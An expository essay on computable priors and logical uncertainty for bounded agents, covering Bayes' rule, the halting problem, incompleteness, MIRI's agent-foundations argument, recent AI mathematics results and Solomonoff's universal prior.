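# Computable priors and logical uncertainty in a bounded agent's world model

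## Background: priors, programs and formal proof

A world model is an agent's set of beliefs about how its surroundings work and what they will do next. In the probabilistic tradition in statistics, philosophy of science and artificial intelligence, an agent needs a prior to build a good world model. The prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. The agent also needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows, and which thinking alone could remove. For example, an engineer who has written down the equations for a bridge but has not solved them is logically uncertain about whether the bridge will stand.

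The well-known ideal for a prior is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, a weighted mixture of everything a program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. The well-known ideal for logic is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No program can compute either, so a bounded agent, one with limited computing time and memory, needs computable substitutes. Much of the research is about which properties of the ideals a substitute can keep, and following it requires a little probability, computability theory and logic.

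### Bayes' rule and the prior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after some data $D$ have arrived:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the data under the hypothesis. $P(D)$ is the sum of $P(H)\,P(D \mid H)$ over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

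Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and an agent considers two hypotheses. Under "constant", the device always prints 1, and under "coin", each digit is independently 1 with probability 1/2. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and then sees three 1s. It multiplies each prior by the probability of three 1s under that hypothesis, which gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "constant" and 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 for "coin". The total is 9/16, so "constant" now has probability (1/2) / (9/16) = 8/9, and "coin" has 1/9. The agent's probability that the next digit is 1 is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 0.94.

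Another agent starts with a probability of 1/100 on "constant". After the same three digits, the same rule raises this to 8/107, about 0.07, and the agent's forecast for another 1 is about 0.54. Both agents calculated correctly, but they disagree because they started from different priors. More data would narrow the gap, since after ten 1s the sceptical agent would reach 0.91. But an agent that started with a probability of zero on "constant" would stay at zero whatever it saw, because the rule multiplies the prior probability.

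In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) describes the prior as an expression of inductive assumptions. On the standard Bayesian view that Sterkenburg sketches, rationality requires an agent to have coherent beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, but does not otherwise constrain its prior.

The agent can also update one digit at a time. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new digit, then rescales the weights. At every step, its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. This assumes the agent knows $P(D \mid H)$ for each hypothesis. When the hypotheses are programs, the agent has to run them to find these probabilities, and whether that can succeed is a question of computability.

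### Programs and the halting problem

The standard definition of a program goes back to Alan Turing's paper of 1936–7. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. At each step the machine reads one square. Its state and what it reads determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine needs only two rules to print 0101… on a blank tape: in state one, write 0, move right and enter state two; in state two, write 1, move right and return to state one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that such machines can solve every problem that any mechanical procedure can solve. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because it equates an informal idea with a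 formal one, but there is no known counterexample.

A machine's rules are a finite text, which we can encode as a number, so one machine can take another's code as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the code of any machine and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step.

Some programs halt and others run forever. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if it is still running, waiting longer can never confirm that it will run forever. The halting problem is to find a single program that, given any program and any input, correctly reports in finite time whether that program halts on that input.

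No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose one could, and call it $H$. Then build a program $D$ that takes the code of any program $M$ and uses $H$ to check whether $M$ halts when given its own code as input. If $H$ reports that $M$ halts, $D$ loops forever. If $H$ reports that $M$ does not halt, $D$ halts. Now run $D$ on its own code. If $D$ halts, then $H$ must have reported that $D$ runs forever, and if $D$ runs forever, then $H$ must have reported that $D$ halts, so $H$ is wrong either way. The argument rules out a method that works for all programs, but not methods that settle particular cases.

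### Three grades of computability

A probability is a real number, with infinitely many digits, so computing one means approximating it. The quality of the approximation matters a lot to an agent that uses it.

A number is computable if there is a program that, given any precision, always finishes and returns a value within that precision of the number. For example, π is computable.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing estimates that converge to it, even if there is no known bound on the remaining error. For example, number all the programs that take no input, and let $h$ be the number between 0 and 1 whose $k$-th binary digit after the point is 1 if program $k$ halts and 0 if it does not. We can estimate $h$ by starting at 0, running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $1/2^k$ whenever program $k$ halts. The estimate converges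 to $h$ and never exceeds it. Yet $h$ is not computable. If it were, we could tell when the estimate was less than $1/2^k$ below $h$. After that, no program numbered $k$ or lower that was still running could ever halt, because its halting would push the estimate above $h$. We could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

A quantity is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses converge to it, even if nothing indicates when they are close. One example is the quantity that equals 1 if program $A$ halts and program $B$ does not, and 0 otherwise. A program can run both and start with the guess 0. It changes the guess to 1 if $A$ halts while $B$ is still running, and back to 0 if $B$ halts later. The guess changes at most twice, so it converges, but it may still change as long as $B$ is running.

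The ratio of two quantities can have a lower grade of computability than either quantity. If a program approximates both from below, increases in the numerator raise the estimated ratio and increases in the denominator lower it, so in general the ratio is only limit-computable. Bayes' rule divides one probability by another, so predictions may have a lower grade than the prior they come from.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) argue that a probability that is only limit-computable is as useless to finite reasoners as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. An obvious defence is that statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit of large samples. Mercier et al. reply that those results come with rates of convergence, so a scientist can judge whether a sample is large enough, whereas a limit-computable probability comes with no rate.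 Their conclusion is fair for an agent that must act by a deadline, but a limit-computable quantity can still serve as a standard for judging methods the agent can run.

### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory consists of axioms, written in a precise language, and rules of inference. A program must be able to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof. Because a program can check proofs, a program can also list all the theorems by going through every finite text and outputting the last sentence of each valid proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves the sentence or its negation.

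Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property that its language can express, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

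A sentence of PA can express that program $p$ outputs 0, even though PA's vocabulary has no word for "program", because numbers can encode computations. A snapshot of a running machine (the contents of the tape, the machine's position and its state) is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it. A run that ends is a finite list of snapshots, and a single number can encode the whole list. The sentence states that some number $c$ encodes a run of $p$ that starts from a blank tape, follows $p$'s rules from each snapshot to the next, and stops with 0 on the tape. PA can express each of these conditions in terms of addition and multiplication.

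If $p$ outputs 0, PA proves the sentence, because it can verify the particular $c$. If $p$ stops with some other output, PA proves the negation. If $p$ runs forever, the sentence is false, but PA may be unable to prove its negation. Scott Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* gives the example of a program that goes through a theory's proofs one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program that searches PA's proofs runs forever. PA can't prove that it does, because that would amount to proving PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

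### Incompleteness and completions

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, states that any consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there is a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes. Adding that sentence as an axiom produces another incomplete theory, since the theorem applies to the enlarged theory too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls such theories essentially incomplete.

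Gödel's proof constructs a sentence that is equivalent, within the theory, to its own unprovability. Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* takes a shorter route, through a problem he calls consistent guessing. Given any program, a solver must answer "yes" if the program outputs 0 and "no" if it outputs 1. If the program never stops, the solver must still answer, but either answer is acceptable.

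Suppose we want a program that always stops and, given the code of a program $M$, answers "yes" if $M$ outputs 0 on its own code and "no" if it outputs 1. This looks much easier than the halting problem, but no program can do it. If some program $P$ could, we could build a program $Q$ that runs $P$ on the code of $M$, then outputs 1 if $P$ answers "yes" and 0 if $P$ answers "no". $Q$ always stops because $P$ always answers. When $Q$ runs on its own code, it therefore outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, $P$ must have answered "yes", but then $Q$ would output 1. If it outputs 1, $P$ must have answered "no", but then $Q$ would output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $P$ cannot exist.

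Incompleteness follows from the unsolvability of the consistent guessing problem. If a program could list the theorems of a consistent and complete theory that expresses facts about programs as PA does, it could solve the problem by searching the list for "$M$ outputs 0" or its negation. Completeness guarantees that one of them appears, and consistency guarantees that it is the right one whenever $M$ stops, since the theory already proves the truth about runs that end. So there is no such theory. The argument doesn't require the theorems to be true, so it also rules out theories that are wrong about programs that never stop.

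A completion of a theory is a consistent extension that decides every sentence of the theory's language. If PA is consistent, it has completions. The standard way to build one is to start with PA's axioms and go through all the sentences in order, adding each one unless the axioms and earlier additions refute it, in which case its negation is added. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is one completion. Others contain falsehoods, such as the sentence that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA succeeds. PA cannot refute that sentence, so adding it produces no contradiction. Each completion fully describes one way arithmetic might be that is consistent with PA's axioms. A reasoner who is uncertain about arithmetic can therefore put a prior over completions, much as the agent with the digit-printing device put one over "constant" and "coin".

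PA has no computable completion. A program that decided which sentences belong to one could solve the consistent guessing problem by checking whether the completion contains "$M$ outputs 0". Salehi's *Gödel's incompleteness phenomenon* (2014) treats this as the computational content of Gödel's result: every consistent theory has a completion, but for some theories no program can list one.

The recipe breaks down when it must determine whether the stock refutes a sentence, because the search for a refutation may never end. A program can still assume no refutation exists until it finds one, then revise its later choices. This makes the completion limit-computable, but Mercier and colleagues prove that, for any completion, no program can list either the sentences in it or those left out. The task is still easier than solving the halting problem. A solution to that problem would also solve consistent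 guessing, but Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proves that no program can reliably decide halting with the help of an arbitrary consistent guesser.

### Computable and fast enough to use

Turing's definition sets no limit on time or tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Whether a given sentence has a proof in PA of at most 100 symbols is computable, because a program can check every text of that length or less. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than $10^{130}$ such texts. A cleverer search might be far quicker, but the definition does not require one. Computer scientists have a stricter notion, and usually call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed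 power of the length of its input.

A proof that no program can compute something applies to every agent that runs on a computer, however fast the computer is. But a proof that a prior or an assignment of probabilities to sentences is computable does not show whether any bounded agent could finish the calculation in time to use the answer.

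## The argument that an accurate world model needs both

The case that a bounded agent needs both a computable prior and a treatment of logical uncertainty comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Its parts appear in a research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and in two later works, Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019). Together they make an argument with four premises:

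1. An agent in an open-ended world needs a prior over a very wide class of hypotheses.
2. The agent is itself a computation, so it can use only what is computable.
3. Knowing a hypothesis is different from knowing its consequences.
4. Nobody can be confident in a practical method without knowing what it approximates.

An accurate world model needs a computable prior because of premises 1 and 2, and a way to handle logical uncertainty because of premise 3. Premise 4 explains why these researchers wanted a theory of both rather than just programs that seem to work.

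### How wide the hypotheses must be

Suppose an agent's only hypotheses are the possible biases of a coin, and it observes a device that prints 0 and 1 alternately. The agent will settle on a bias of about 1/2 and will never predict a digit better than chance, even though a machine with two rules can print the whole sequence. More data cannot help, because no coin hypothesis lets one digit depend on the digit before it.

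Designers can add the pattern to the list if they know it, but Soares points out that they may not know what to add. The universe looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries, and today's physics may also be mistaken or incomplete. An agent meant to learn more than its programmers know should not start with hypotheses that depend on their physics being correct.

An obvious objection is that a narrow class is often good enough. There is even a guarantee for agents whose hypotheses are all false. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of each hypothesis as an expert, and its prior probability as the agent's initial trust in that expert. The agent's probability for the data $D$ is a sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least $P(H)\,P(D \mid H)$ for any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

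$$-\log_2 P(D) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(D \mid H) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(H)}$$

The left side is the agent's total loss in bits, where the loss on each forecast is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The agent's regret relative to $H$, which is its loss minus that of $H$, is therefore at most $\log_2 (1/P(H))$. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is about 6.6 bits however long the sequence, so the agent will predict well if any of the hypotheses does.

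However, an agent can forecast almost as well as its best hypothesis and still have a poor world model. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the true hypothesis is missing, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and it may misidentify causes. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only "1 comes up three-quarters of the time" and "1 comes up a quarter of the time", with equal priors. Its regret relative to either hypothesis never exceeds one bit. But each 1 triples the odds in favour of the three-quarters hypothesis, and each 0 divides them by three. As the tosses continue, sometimes 1s will be far ahead and sometimes 0s will, so the agent will forever switch between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. When 1s lead by five, the odds are 243 to 1, and the agent forecasts another 1 with probability about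 0.75 when the true chance is 0.5.

A narrow class can therefore serve an agent whose designers know the domain well. In an unfamiliar domain, a wide class is safer. Going from 100 equally weighted hypotheses to a million raises the limit on regret only from 6.6 bits to about 20, so the agent needs little extra evidence. The main difficulty is computing the predictions of a million hypotheses. Designers should be reluctant to leave hypotheses out, but this argument doesn't show that the class must contain every computable hypothesis, as Solomonoff's does.

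### An agent made of the same parts as its world

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the agent's position with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than that world and made of the same parts. Most theories of ideal reasoning describe agents like Alexei. One is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment to choose its actions. No program can compute AIXI's own choices, so AIXI could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

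Premise 2 relies on the Church–Turing thesis. But even if some physical process violated the thesis, an agent that runs on ordinary computers could not use that process.

The premise allows approximation. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a bounded reasoner could begin with a rough version of an ideal prior and refine it over time. A natural rough version would consider only short programs that take at most $t$ steps between observations. But Soares points out that to use such a prior, the agent must run all those programs, which takes it more than $t$ steps. A program that simulated the agent's world in full would have to simulate the agent too, so it would also need more than $t$ steps. The agent therefore gives zero probability to every full description of a world that contains it.

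The problem is less severe if the agent needs only a simplified model of itself. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, proposed such a model and noted that people seem to predict their own conversations this way. Another commenter replied that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which involves logical uncertainty. Learning about a world that contains the learner, which researchers call naturalized induction, has further difficulties. But even this simple case suggests that the agent needs some hypotheses that it cannot run to completion.

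### The Rube Goldberg box

Soares and Fallenstein explain premise 3 with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated contraption, which takes a ball from the input and drops it into one of the outputs. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain about where the ball will come out. But someone with the complete blueprints may be just as uncertain, because following the ball past every lever and ramp would take too long.

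Standard probability theory can describe only the uncertainty of the person without the blueprints. Suppose the blueprints imply that the ball comes out of the top chute. Then "these are the blueprints, and the ball comes out of the bottom" is a contradiction, so its probability must be zero, and the top chute must have probability one given the blueprints. A person who studies the blueprints for a minute and gives each chute a probability of one half is therefore violating the laws of probability, even though the estimate is sensible.

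One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) objected that when logic settles a claim, its probability has to be zero or one only if the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they respect all logical relations. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that one can technically assign unrelated probabilities to a claim and its negation. But such numbers don't help anyone reason about the claim, so Soares concluded that coherence has to be weakened more carefully.

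The box also shows why a prior alone is not enough. Suppose the agent has two possible blueprints, A and B, gives each a prior of 1/2, and sees the ball come out of the top. To update by Bayes' rule, it needs to know how probable that was under each blueprint. If it has not traced the ball through either machine, it cannot tell whether the observation refutes A, B, both or neither. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about hypotheses in general, that an agent that doesn't know what a belief implies doesn't know how much credit to give it for its predictions.

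After a rough inspection, the agent might assign a probability of 0.9 to machine A sending the ball to the top, and 0.3 to machine B doing so. Using these as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. An hour later, the agent may finish tracing machine A and discover that it sends the ball to the bottom, which rules A out. A treatment of logical uncertainty has to specify how the agent gets numbers like 0.9 and 0.3, and how it should revise them as it thinks. Without such a treatment, the agent cannot use evidence to learn about any hypothesis too complicated to work through, no matter how good its prior is.

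A reasoner can use experience to assign probabilities to the results of some unfinished calculations, treating them like rolls of a die. Soares notes that after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should be as confident that some distant digit is a 5 as that it is a 3, even without a proof that all digits are equally common. But frequencies are less useful for a bridge of a new design, and they don't capture logical connections, such as the fact that one digit cannot be both 5 and 3.

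Situations like the one with the box are common. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still infer only very roughly what will happen. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that may need some degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before the agent has any proof.

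### The chess analogy

Soares and Fallenstein use an analogy from the history of chess to answer the objection that an artificial agent's designers may not need a theory of logical uncertainty, since people reason about bridges and programs without one.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, which its exhibitor presented as a chess-playing machine. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out algebra because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent's reply is not fixed. He concluded that no mere machine could play chess.

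In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play chess perfectly. The possible continuations of a game form a branching tree, and the machine works backwards from the finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. The full tree is far too large to search, so a practical program can instead look a few moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions where it stops, and work backwards from those.

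Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would have been hard to justify confidence in any chess program before anyone understood trees and backtracking. They think confidence in a system requires knowing exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why it should solve it. Researchers can't explain why a system works until they have one to examine, but they can study the problem in advance. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for reasoning in general what Shannon had done for chess.

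A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* objects to the claim that a practical agent "approximates" an ideal one. The commenter says that many theories of ideal reasoning amount to searching through all practical strategies and following the best. An agent that can actually run is just one of those strategies and does no such search, so comparing it with the ideal cannot explain why it works. Saying that it approximates the ideal is like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every chess player and give more weight to those with better records".

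Another commenter replied with Shannon's method. A full search of the game tree is impossible, but a program that searches a few moves ahead and roughly evaluates the resulting positions plays decent chess. The critic answered that one ideal can have many approximations, some much better than others, and gave π as an example. Five terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.34, while five terms of the series 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + … give 3.140. Both series converge to π, so convergence alone cannot explain why the second is so much more accurate after five terms.

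The critic is right that an ideal does not by itself justify confidence in a method. But without knowing the value of π, or at least how to bound the error, nobody could tell which series approximated it better. Premise 4 is easier to defend as a claim about measurement, namely that an ideal defines what counts as an error. Designers still have to show that their method's errors are small.

### Heuristics without a theory

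Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that the theory would matter in practice. One expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and thought problems about proving theorems had little relevance. Another thought that people would train systems to reason well, and that the systems' reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question".

Soares agreed that advanced AI will almost certainly not be built on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best available language for claims such as "this program outputs 7", and Soares said the institute would happily switch to better tools. The papers were also not meant to provide practical algorithms. A reviewer complained that the method in *Inductive Coherence*, a MIRI paper on probabilities for mathematical sentences, takes double-exponential time. Soares replied that the method was progress because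 earlier ideals could not be computed at all.

Soares also argued that if a heuristic approximates a method that would not work, it probably won't work well either. This is too strong as a general rule. No program can shorten every file without losing information, yet, as a commenter on *Embedded World-Models* points out, people compress files every day, because real data have a lot of structure. A heuristic can work in the actual world even if no method could work in every possible world. Soares's warning applies more strongly to a system that has to reason about itself, because the problem that makes the exact method fail is part of the system's task.

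One reviewer raised a more detailed objection, caring less about what a method does in the limit than about whether a particular system is behaving reasonably now. A system that misses patterns can be safe if its probabilities are well calibrated, so that things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But a method that is guaranteed to reason well eventually may, before then, be certain of something false. The reviewer preferred to study working systems such as the Go program AlphaGo, which in effect estimates the probability of winning from each position. If AlphaGo can win from a position it can reach in one move, its estimate for the current position should reflect that. This test is a good example of how to study a real system, but it also supports MIRI's case, since the reviewer relied on the existing theory of game trees to state it.

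MIRI's main reason for distrusting a purely empirical approach is that a system may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features the researchers thought relevant would not have revealed this solution. The experiment shows that a search can find solutions its designers never thought of, but not that a theory of logical uncertainty would have predicted this one.

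Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The reviewers were less pessimistic about that than MIRI. Neither side claimed that capable AI would be impossible without the theory. Even according to the 2014 agenda, poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce superintelligence.

### What AI systems' mathematics adds

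AI systems have since become very good at mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown et al., 2026) lists some of the main results of 2026. AI systems disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed. They also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, reaching infinite speeds.

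Nobody designed these systems around a theory of logical uncertainty. According to Levine, even the engineers who build today's AI often cannot understand how it thinks, except by reading the text it produces as it reasons. So the theory is not needed for great mathematical ability. This does not refute premises 1 to 3, since training may have given the systems a wide prior and workable ways of handling logical uncertainty without anyone designing either. But the case for the theory now has to rest on assurance, meaning good reason to trust a system's judgements.

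If a finished proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, mathematicians don't need to trust the system that found it or know what its reasoning approximates. This is an important exception to premise 4. But the check covers only the statement as written, which may not be what people meant. Jenne and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures from randomly chosen recent papers, and the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Some of the counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which the mathematicians had probably not meant to include. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of the proposed solutions, but no human experts checked them.

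Anyone who must act on an unproved claim has no proof to check, so they depend on the system's probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested one kind of probability, a model's estimate of its own chance of solving a problem. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one, and to state that chance. They then let it work on the problems for about three weeks. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 were left.

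The model's average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine of the 87 problems. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored better, with an average squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.351. Still, the forecasts were informative about which problems were easier. The model solved 24% of the problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success (four of 17), and 7% of the rest (five of 70).

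The model's selection of problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. It listed only problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and such a list tends to collect problems whose chances it has overestimated. The model also forecast whether it would settle each conjecture, not whether the conjecture was true. It could misjudge which conjectures it can settle and still give sensible odds on their truth. Even so, predicting where one's own reasoning will lead is a case of logical uncertainty, and a system with considerable mathematical ability did badly at it.

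Khaitan and colleagues detected the problem by comparing forecasts with results, much as the 2016 reviewers had recommended. The model solved about 5% of the problems to which it gave a 50 to 59% chance, and three of the eight to which it gave 80 to 89%, so a user could correct its stated chances by replacing them with these observed rates. This correction requires no theory of logical uncertainty, but it is reliable only for problems similar to those in the test. To trust the model's probabilities on a new kind of question, a user would need either new results to compare them with or a reason to expect its reasoning to carry over.

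## Solomonoff's universal prior and why it cannot be computed

To avoid leaving out an important hypothesis, an agent could try to include every hypothesis that a program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964, and Leonid Levin defined it rigorously a few years later. No program can compute this prior, because an agent using it would learn every pattern that a program can generate.

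### What a mixture guarantees

The universal prior is a kind of Bayesian mixture. Start with a list of hypotheses $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability, under hypothesis $i$, that the data begin with the string $x$ of 0s and 1s. Give each hypothesis a positive weight $w_i$, so that the weights add up to at most one. The mixture is the weighted sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

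and its forecast that the digit $a$ follows $x$ is $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$.

For example, a small mixture might contain "always 1" with weight 1/2, "alternate" (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with weight 1/4, and a fair coin with weight 1/4. It gives the string 1 a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, and the string 1, 0 a probability of 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, because "always 1" contributes nothing to the second sum. After a 1, the probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore (5/16) / (7/8) = 5/14, or about 0.36.

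The mixture satisfies $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every string $x$, a property called dominance. Its regret relative to hypothesis $i$ is therefore at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, however long the data are and whatever process produces them. In the small mixture, the total loss is at most one bit greater than that of "always 1" and at most two bits greater than that of the coin.

A predictor can give every string a positive probability and still lack this property. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) compares a fair coin, which gives a string of $n$ zeros a probability of $2^{-n}$, with the rule "always 0", which gives it a probability of one. No constant factor covers the ratio of $2^n$ for all $n$, so the coin's regret is unbounded.

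If one of the hypotheses in the list generates the data, the mixture's forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Solomonoff proved a stronger version in 1978 that bounds the total error. Let $p_0, p_1$ be the true probabilities of the next digit and $q_0, q_1$ the mixture's forecasts, and measure the error by $(\sqrt{p_0}-\sqrt{q_0})^2 + (\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{q_1})^2$. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, derives the theorem from the regret bound. At each step, this error is at most the mixture's expected regret on that step, using natural logarithms. Over all steps, the expected regrets sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the true hypothesis, so the expected total error is also at most $\ln(1/w)$. This implies convergence, because the expected total would be infinite if the forecasts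 had a positive probability of missing by some fixed amount infinitely often.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The expected total error is then at most 13.9. A forecast of 0.9 for a digit whose true probability is 0.5 adds 0.21 to the total, so the mixture makes fewer than 66 errors of that size on average, however long the data continue.

### Two definitions of the universal prior

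A monotone machine reads a stream of input digits and prints output digits that it cannot erase. One such machine follows three rules. If the input begins with 0, it prints 1s forever. If the input begins with 10, it prints 1, 0, 1, 0, … forever. If the input begins with 11, it copies the rest of the input to the output. When fair coin tosses determine the input digits, the machine prints all 1s with probability 1/2, alternates with probability 1/4, and copies coin tosses with probability 1/4. This is exactly the small mixture.

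Solomonoff's prior replaces this simple machine with a universal one, $U$, which can imitate any other monotone machine if its input starts with the right code. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that $U$ prints $x$, possibly followed by more digits, when its input is random:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum is over every program $p$ that is just long enough to make $U$ print $x$, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. A random input starts with a particular ten-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024, so shorter programs contribute more.

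The second definition is a mixture, $M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$, where the $\nu_i$ are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is a probability-like function whose values may sum to less than one, which allows for machines that stop printing. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the two definitions give the same family of priors, with at least one for each choice of machine or weights. Young notes that if the shortest code that makes $U$ imitate some machine has $K$ digits, the prior's regret relative to that machine is at most about $K$ bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) cite a related result about wrong guesses in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make $E$ errors on average, the universal prior makes only on the order of $\sqrt{E}$ more.

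The breadth of the universal prior solves a problem that simpler priors have. Suppose an agent wants to know what fraction of ravens are black, and spreads its prior evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. After it sees $n$ ravens, all black, the probability that the next $k$ are all black is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$. After 1,000 black ravens, the agent is 99% sure that the next ten will all be black, but only about 0.1% sure that the next million will be. The hypothesis that all ravens are black always has probability zero, because it corresponds to a single point on the scale.

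Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider putting half of the prior on the hypothesis that all ravens are black. After 100 black ravens, the probability of that hypothesis is then 101/102, about 99%. But this favours one hypothesis for no stated reason, and the fraction of black ravens might instead be exactly 1/2 or $1/\pi$. No prior can give every real number a positive weight, because there are too many of them. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable number, which is possible because each has a program and programs can be put in a list.

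### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published a proof in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a single, final definition of how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam argued that such a definition should be able to learn whatever scientists could. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability it assigns to the pattern's next digit should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. He argued that people should also be able to use the definition, so a program must be able to compute it.

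One of Putnam's examples was the law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam held that scientists' existing methods could establish it, and that an adequate account of those methods must therefore allow for it.

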